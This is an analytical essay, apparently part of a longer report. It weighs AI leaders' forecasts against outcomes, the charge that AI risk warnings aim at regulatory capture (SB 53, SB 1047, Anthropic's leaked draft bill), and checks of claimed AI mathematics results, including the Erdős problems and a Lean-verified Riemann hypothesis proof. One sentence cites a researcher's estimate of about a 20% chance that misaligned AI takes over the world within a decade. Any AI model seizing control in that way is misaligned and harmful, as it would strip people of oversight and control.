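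Amodei had told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first part. Amodei's claim worried Greenblatt more than the missed deadline did, and he notes that Amodei had an incentive to make the forecast look correct. I think he is right that the claim matters more, because anyone can get a six-month forecast wrong, but Amodei could have found out what share of his own company's code AI was writing.

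The share of code written by AI kept rising. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool said he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). By May, AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's leadership put the share above 90%, counting scripts and experimental code (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*).

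On the stricter count, Anthropic was still short of 90% after 14 months, about three times as long as the middle of Amodei's range. He correctly predicted that AI would soon write most of the code, but it took longer than he expected. A critic who had dismissed the forecast as pure marketing would have been very surprised by 2026.

Even if he had been right about the date, the figure would have been a poor measure of useful work. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, so the amount of code can rise much faster than the amount of useful work. Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate was that its best model increased their output fourfold, and it thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

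Musk's record is worse. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, quotes the April 2024 forecast from the table alongside one from 31 August 2026, in which Musk says AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Between the two, Musk said superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or, failing that, in 2026 "for sure". The dates in his longer-range forecasts also keep getting later. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports his forecast from July 2026. He had also said five years in 2020 and, for AI that exceeds all humans put together, in 2024.

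Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. He argues that Musk's errors always go in the direction that raises the value of his shares, and that Musk has no reason to stop as long as reporters repeat each new date without mentioning the old ones. Marcus does not show that the forecasts affect the share price, and a sincere optimist would also predict dates that are always too early. But he identifies a problem that the theory of deep hype leaves out. Musk's forecasts are easy to check, people have checked them, and the failures seem to have done him very little harm. If forecasts like these keep attracting investment, it may be because investors tolerate failed forecasts, rather than because they can't detect them.

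OpenAI's two forecasts turned out better. Its prediction of "very small discoveries" was an understatement, since AI systems had proved open mathematical conjectures by 2026. OpenAI has an obvious interest in high expectations, so it is hard to explain why it set them too low if interest is all that drives such statements. The research intern forecast is a less informative success because OpenAI itself chose the goal, decided what would count as an intern, and announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached it, though the figures it published on how much work its agents do are useful.

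### Simon, Minsky and some mistaken sceptics

*On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from Bender and Hanna's book, describes how Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and other founders of AI research sought funding from the American defence establishment during the Cold War. Bender and Hanna write that these men relied on "huge claims with little to no empirical support", and that today's boosters do the same, mainly in pursuit of high market valuations.

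Simon, one of AI's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* quoted Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, although he later disputed the quotation. No such machine existed by either date.

This is a fair reason to doubt people who build AI when they confidently predict dates, but it is weaker support for the claim that money explains their predictions. Simon and Minsky had no shares to sell, and Bender and Hanna have to point to the Pentagon instead of investors to argue for a financial motive. Another possible explanation is that people who devote their careers to a technology tend to overestimate how fast it will advance, whoever pays them.

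Another of Simon's forecasts shows that a predicted event can still happen after its date has passed. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, until 1997. Still, someone who concluded in 1968 that a computer would never win the title would have made a bigger mistake than Simon and Newell did.

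Sceptics have also got timelines wrong. After Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later. In 2023, language models could not solve a puzzle that asked for a 20-word sequence with particular patterns of repeated words, and Taylor expected that in 2025 they would still fail at something similar that people find easy. She has since marked this prediction as false and says she underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

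Some sceptical forecasts have done well. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor graded this as correct. People can also doubt a particular date without thinking that AI is harmless. Greenblatt had expected Amodei to miss his date for code, but Greenblatt also thinks there is roughly a 20% chance that misaligned AI will take over the world within ten years.

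Many sceptics avoid the problem by not giving specific dates. The AI researcher Andrew Ng says that AGI is "still decades away or longer", a forecast that cannot be proved wrong for a long time unless AGI arrives sooner. If Altman is at fault for making claims that cannot be checked for years, so is Ng, although Ng is not using this forecast to raise billions of dollars.

### What a record says about the next forecast

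Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed forecasts, including six by Musk and two each by Amodei, Altman, Simon and Minsky. The list is easy to misread because it includes only misses. Someone who made six forecasts and got them all wrong would look the same as someone who made a hundred and got 94 right. Four of Musk's six are about self-driving cars, so they may reflect his optimism but are weak evidence about language models.

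Measuring how often a forecaster is right requires a complete record of their forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field led by the venture capitalist Nathan Benaich, publishes one. It made 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025, each for the following twelve months, and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Benaich invests in AI companies and the report grades its own forecasts, but it publishes the reasons for each verdict so readers can disagree. A record like this is weak evidence about the accuracy of AGI forecasts, however, because someone can be good at predicting the next year's products and still have no idea what will happen in ten years.

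Until AGI arrives, every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed must be wrong. In December 2026 the record would contain only failures even if AGI were going to arrive in 2027. The failures are therefore very weak evidence about whether AGI is possible. They are better evidence about the forecasters, particularly those who were confident and then confidently gave a new date.

How much a missed forecast should count against a forecaster depends on how confident they were. Greenblatt reads Amodei's "three to six months" as a probability of about 65% that AI would be writing 90% of the code within six months, and so 35% that it would not, which is what happened. If a sceptic had given that outcome 80%, their probability would have been about 2.3 times Amodei's (0.80 / 0.35). A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide should now favour the sceptic by about 70%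 to 30%. That is a reason to take Amodei's next date less seriously, but not to ignore it. Several misses on unrelated questions would justify a much larger adjustment.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was one to two years away. The same year, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error of that size is trivial for someone asking whether AGI will arrive this century, but it is as large as his January forecast.

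The next such forecast will soon reach its date. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027", but by June 2026 Amodei was allowing another year or two. Greenblatt worried in 2025 that if this forecast failed, the company would admit it late or not at all. If the first date does prove wrong, Anthropic would make its second more credible by saying so plainly than by offering any new argument about scaling.

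## The charge that AI warnings aim at regulatory capture

Amodei addresses his forecasts to lawmakers as well as investors, and he asks lawmakers for rules. Some rival developers and investors think the warnings are meant to secure those rules. They accuse Anthropic, and sometimes OpenAI and Google DeepMind, of frightening governments into passing laws that only the largest AI companies can afford to obey.

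### How a warning could keep out rivals

The economist George Stigler described regulatory capture in 1971. The essay *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives a textbook case in which the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling, accepted gifts from oil companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded and killed eleven people. Capture made oversight too weak in that case, but airlines used it to keep competitors out. According to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), they gained control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that licensed them, and it let in no new major airline over four decades.

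Most of the people who accuse AI companies of capture have something like the airlines in mind. The mechanism has four steps:

1. A leading company warns that future AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Governments respond by requiring licences, tests or audits.
3. These cost about the same for every developer, whatever its size.
4. The leader can pay and smaller rivals cannot, so the leader faces less competition.

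If complying with AI regulation cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). A start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may earn nothing from it directly and cannot recall the copies if a regulator objects.

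If a company wants regulatory capture, it should favour requirements with high fixed costs, resist exemptions for small developers, press for limits on open-weight models, and oppose rules that burden only the largest companies. General support for regulation is poor evidence of this motive, because someone who really fears AI would support regulation too.

The charge can be true even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted the law to stop alcohol sales on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same law because they sold alcohol illegally. In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists. They can sincerely fear extinction while a company profits from the laws they help to pass. This makes the theory more plausible than an accusation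 of lying, but testing it requires looking at which rules the companies sought.

### Licences and extinction in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for AI models above some threshold of capabilities. Senator Peter Welch later asked the witnesses what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman answered that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that the rules should not impose burdens that only companies like his could handle. Gary Marcus, another witness, then added "regulatory capture" as a danger, describing rules so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". The exchange is in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

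Altman himself raised the problem that licensing could pose for small companies when he proposed it. That counts somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture, but he gave up nothing by saying it, and OpenAI's later lobbying is better evidence.

Two weeks after the hearing, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. The statement included no proposal for licences or any other rule, so anyone who saw a commercial motive in it had to read it together with Altman's Senate testimony.

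Researchers at DAIR, Gebru's institute, mainly repeated the complaint about distraction. Alex Hanna, its director of research, wrote with Bender in *Scientific American* that summer that AI was already causing harms such as wrongful arrests, and that regulators should focus on these. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, went further. According to Business Insider, she called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that large technology companies were using to promote their products and strengthen their position.

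Andrew Ng made the charge most directly. In October 2023 he said that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they did not want open-source rivals (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He thought that this fear and the belief that burdensome licensing makes AI safer were bad ideas that would together crush innovation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture and warned that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI" (Tech Newsday, *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*, 2023).

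LeCun was arguing at the time with Hinton, who had left Google that May and had no AI company to protect. The interests of chief executives therefore do not explain Hinton's worry. At most, he was a sincere advocate whose warnings helped companies that stood to profit from regulation.

### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

By 2025 the charge had reached the White House. In February Vice President JD Vance suggested at a summit in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might simply be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In October Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy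 based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had just backed SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose safety information and protects whistleblowers. Clark said the company backed the law because federal progress was slow, and that simple national standards could protect smaller firms.

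The dispute intensified again in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said several people had told him that Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser, repeated the accusation of capture and said a new agency would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues.

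In a post that Kahn summarises, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most capable models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing rather than regulation.

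Kahn mostly sides with Amodei and points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence that they would in frontier AI, where only a handful of companies can afford to compete even without regulation. Amodei's claim about exemptions is easier to check.

### What the companies asked for

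SB 53 supports his argument. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so the start-up in the example above would not have to publish a plan. A company just over the revenue threshold that spent $20 million on compliance would be spending about 4% of its revenue, a burden that would probably not drive it out of business.

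Anthropic may still have had a commercial reason to support the law. It was already publishing a plan of this kind, so the law required little new from it and would have cost a careless rival more. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind published such plans too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its main competitors. A start-up that trains small models also gains slightly from a law that binds only its largest competitors.

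SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, is a harder case. It would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train adopt safety plans, and exposed them to lawsuits if their models caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Self-interest can explain their opposition, since the bill spared small developers, but critics had accused these companies of using fear to get regulation, and here they opposed regulation aimed at catastrophic risk.

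Accounts of Anthropic's position on SB 1047 differ. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that the company publicly opposed the bill. Amodei says he thought the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large company was neutral. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that he drafted alternative structures for the bill himself, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor. Both accounts are partly right, since Anthropic declined in July 2024 to support the bill unless legislators changed it, but told Governor Newsom after they did that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest models and ignored dangerous smaller ones.

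The amendments limited the state's power to sue a company before a catastrophe had happened and dropped a planned new agency. Anthropic had asked for changes of this kind. These are odd requests from a company seeking the protection from competition that the airlines had, because that protection depended on a board that could refuse permission to newcomers.

OpenAI's record in Europe also fits the theory poorly. In June 2023, a month after the Senate hearing, *Time* magazine reported, citing documents, that OpenAI had lobbied the European Commission over the EU's AI Act. The company argued in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as "high-risk", a category that brings expensive obligations. Those obligations would also have applied to smaller developers of such systems, so a company trying to raise its rivals' costs should have welcomed them. Fortune (2025)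 reported that Altman returned to the Senate two years after asking it to consider licensing, and stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow down American AI.

A critic could reply that OpenAI wanted regulators to focus on future systems so that they would leave its current products alone. That is a reasonable reading of the European documents, but it is a different theory, in which companies talk about the future to get weaker rules.

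Researchers who study lobbying mostly worry about weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts, whose main concern was that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, as a way companies could achieve this. For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, AIAL, a research group on AI accountability, searched 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits, and found 249 cases that matched known patterns of corporate capture. The count covers reported attempts and connections, so it doesn't show how often they changed a rule.

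Spending follows the same pattern. Technology companies spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in a single year, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit*, while one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI had about €2 million. In the United States, opponents of state AI rules launched a political fund called Leading the Future in August 2025, with more than $100 million committed. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Amodei says the company has also worked for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that it played a key part in passing one in Illinois.

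Much of the AI industry is spending money to oppose heavy regulation, which is evidence against the claim that the industry plans to scare lawmakers into imposing it. Anthropic is the exception, so Sacks's charge fits it best, but its record on exemptions is also the hardest to reconcile with that charge.

Anthropic's position on open-weight models fits the charge better. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download, matched the best American models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei called that month for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) that help China build such models. He did not ask for a blanket ban. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his plan to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic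 drugs never reach the market.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls on freely released models, since a free model of similar quality limits what it can charge. But someone worried about misuse would want the same controls, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies. Support for the controls therefore does little to show which motive is behind it.

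### The leaked bill

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Safety advocates were furious, and their complaint was the opposite of Sacks's.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that was already before Congress. Both require outside evaluators to assess AI companies. Under Anthropic's draft, however, the evaluators could certify themselves, which one policy expert thought would lead them to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of releasing the model.

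Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would have let the government act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). It would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including the California and Illinois laws that Anthropic had supported.

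This differs greatly from Amodei's June 2026 essay, which asked for a federal agency that could stop a release. Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety. Mowshowitz reaches a similar view in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who defended the draft by saying that its risk thresholds came directly from Californian law and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws. Amodei later took responsibility for the mistakes, but said he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill.

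That excuse drew criticism. One critic, in a post that 凤凰网 quotes, asked why the head of a private company was designing American laws at all. The question is fair even if the laws are good, and the answer does not depend on whether Anthropic gains from them.

The draft is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's interests influence the rules it proposes. But it counts against the theory that Anthropic wants expensive rules to destroy its rivals, because cheap audits are cheap for start-ups too. Sacks accuses the company of seeking rules that are too strict, while Hashim accuses it of seeking rules that are too weak. If strict rules and weak rules both count as proof of capture, no proposal could clear the company. To be credible, accusers should say in advance what an honest proposal from Anthropic would look like.

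### Capture without a plot

Companies can gain from regulation without having planned to. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators have to learn about it from the companies they regulate.

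The arrangement that looks most like capture came from the Trump administration itself, which met leading AI companies at the White House in August 2026 and agreed on a voluntary framework for submitting new models for government review up to 30 days before release. The administration decided not to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that smaller developers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, so their developers avoid the review but can't get the approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

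In June, President Trump had ordered officials to develop the framework. By mid-July, the administration had twice restricted or delayed access to new models over fears about hacking, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios. Those models already existed, so officials did not need a forecast of AGI to be alarmed, although extinction warnings may have made them more receptive to concerns about AI.

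### The accusers' interests

The people who make the charge of capture would often gain if governments ignored the warnings. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Baker is also an investor, and Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups. LeCun worked for Meta when he accused the three chief executives. Meta was giving away the weights of its models and would have suffered from limits on doing so. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied other companies behind a letter supporting open models. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so it does better when there are more developers.

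The accusers' own interests don't prove them wrong, any more than Anthropic's interests prove Amodei wrong. But they do mean that Sacks is not a neutral observer either. The text of SB 53 is better evidence of whether the law spares small companies than the word of an investor or an executive.

Some critics also assume that people who warn about AI and people who sell it are on the same side. The reaction to the leaked bill suggests otherwise, and the split became more public a month later. On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Amodei had signed the same organisation's extinction statement in 2023. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They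 counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They included Max Tegmark, who has warned about superintelligence for years, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of such warnings. So the number of signatures does not measure how many people fear extinction. But the organisation behind the best-known extinction warning attacked Anthropic on the eve of the company's first day of trading, which makes it hard to see that organisation as part of Anthropic's marketing.

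### Marcus on helping the companies by accident

Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who feared AGI wanted to slow AI down but instead helped the companies building it. By insisting that AGI was imminent, he says, they gave the companies free publicity, made them "tremendously wealthy" and convinced the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

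Marcus's main example is the quarrel between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei would not let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that the hype was part of why Hegseth pressed so hard.

He offers this only as a "perhaps". The claim is hard to test because a defence secretary might want a technology that can find security flaws and analyse intelligence regardless of what anyone says about AGI. The episode also fits badly with Sacks's account. If Anthropic's warnings were meant to win over the government, they had failed by the time the government was fighting the company over a contract.

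The general mechanism is plausible, though, and has a famous precedent. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and their warning helped start the American programme that built one. Szilard later campaigned against using the bomb. His warning had the effect Marcus describes, but he was right that a bomb was possible.

Marcus has separate reasons for thinking that AGI is not close. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", because language models broke the rules of chess, miscounted letters and struggled with unfamiliar problems. He also saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists in anything but menial work. AI systems have since proved open mathematical conjectures, so that last point no longer holds. His complaint about reliability has held up better.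 These are the claims that bear on when AGI will arrive, and their truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has profited from the warnings.

### If someone proved the charge

If a leaked memo showed that Anthropic's leaders had decided to talk about extinction because they expected licensing to put their smaller rivals out of business, lawmakers would have good reason to rewrite any rules the company had helped draft. They would also have good reason to get their estimates of the danger from someone else.

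The memo would be much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. A company with such a plan would tell lawmakers that powerful AI was close whether or not it was, so its forecast would carry no information. A reader might have put the chance of AGI by 2029 at 15% based on benchmarks and computing trends, then raised it to 25% because Amodei seemed to know what he was talking about. After reading the memo, she should return to 15%. She has no reason to go lower, because the benchmarks and trends have not changed.

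A plan to capture regulators would require some confidence in the technology, because keeping rivals out of a market is worth the effort only if the market will be valuable. An executive's lobbying for such rules is therefore a reason to think he expects AI to be profitable, but profitable AI could fall far short of AGI. Airlines, for example, also sought protection from competition for a business that used ordinary technology.

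Sacks does not seem to think the charge refutes the forecast either. He summed up the August dispute by saying that Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies believe "it is too powerful to centralize".

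## Two company claims that were called hype and then checked

Sacks and Amodei disagree about AI that nobody has built yet, so outsiders cannot test who is right. Claims about existing models are easier to check. Critics accused OpenAI of hype over a claim about mathematics in October 2025, and Anthropic over a claim about hacking in April 2026. Both companies profit when people think their models are powerful. If this profit motive were enough to show that a claim is false, both claims should have turned out false.

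### Ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, some minor and some deep, and often offered cash prizes for solving them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then made the stronger claim that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades.

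Sellke's phrase was accurate and Weil's was not. Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers by other people.

Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing", and LeCun joked that OpenAI had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, recounts that Weil deleted the post and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. Nusca concluded that GPT-5 was definitely a better search engine, but hardly the next Gauss.

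The Decoder asked why leading researchers would share such dramatic claims without checking them, in a field with "billions at stake". Money is one possible reason, but two hobbyists with no AI company to promote made the same mistake two months later. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university without a degree, used an OpenAI model to prove Erdős Problem 333. Barreto announced the proof on Christmas morning as probably the first of its kind. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. Barreto admitted that this was the second time he had made this mistake, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Wanting to be first seems to be enough to cause this error, though a commercial motive may make it more likely.

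OpenAI's critics had interests too. Hassabis and LeCun worked for its rivals and had reason to enjoy its embarrassment, but they were right. Bloom's knowledge of his own list showed that Weil was wrong.

### What AI had proved by December 2026

Barreto and Price kept trying, and by 4 January 2026 they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728. This time nobody could find an earlier solution. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its search through 700 problems from Bloom's site had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The team reported the two figures separately, which Weil had not done.

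On 20 May, seven months after Weil's post, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem, one of his best known. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed Erdős's answer. The model's proof used tools from a distant branch of mathematics, and OpenAI published it with comments from nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.

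On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It said each result cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Leaving out that number can mislead people even if everything OpenAI said is true. If the model had tried a thousand problems and solved ten, each solution would have cost about $200,000.

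In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society calls the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics. It also asks who deserves the credit, since the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and models worked together.

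A month later OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release:

- OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved, and another 27% as solved in special cases.
- For 42% it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.
- Within four days there were three withdrawals and 14 repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.
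- The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9%.

OpenAI reported the number of attempts this time, so readers can see that the achievement is extraordinary and that the model failed far more often than it succeeded.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest test of the idea that a claim is false because a company profits from it came on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before, and Alpöge wrote that "the precise timing is horrible", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

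He said he had obtained the result on 16 November, two days before Anthropic priced its shares, and had held it back until after the pricing, so the announcement could not have raised the offer price. Still, his employer had just gone public, and no human had read the proof he was announcing. The version in ordinary mathematical prose was more than 250,000 pages long, so he published only the Lean code, which has 17 million lines.

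Nobody had to take his word for it. Volunteers who use Lean and maintain Mathlib, its library of mathematics, spent the next day checking the code. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they established:

1. The formal statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in number theory had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people did this separately and got the same result.
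3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

The first and third checks are needed because a computer can verify a proof of the wrong statement. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet compared its formal statements with the original problems.

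In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) published a log of the checks he ran at MIT. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only to run checking programs that other people had written. Anyone can run those programs without Claude, so the checks can be repeated without relying on an Anthropic product.

Companies choose which of their successes to announce, so a list of announcements can exaggerate progress even when every item on it is true. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoids much of this bias by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a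 quarter of human results over the previous decade. This is evidence against some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through enough cases.

### Mathematicians who accept the capability and still object

In June 2026 a group of mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration, telling policymakers "Don't believe the hype" and pointing out that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, as The Next Web reported. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, endorsed it.

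In September Scholze and 24 other Fields medallists signed a second declaration. Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) gives the text, according to which language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". The two declarations are consistent, but anyone who took the incentive in June as evidence that AI could not solve such problems would have had to change their mind by September.

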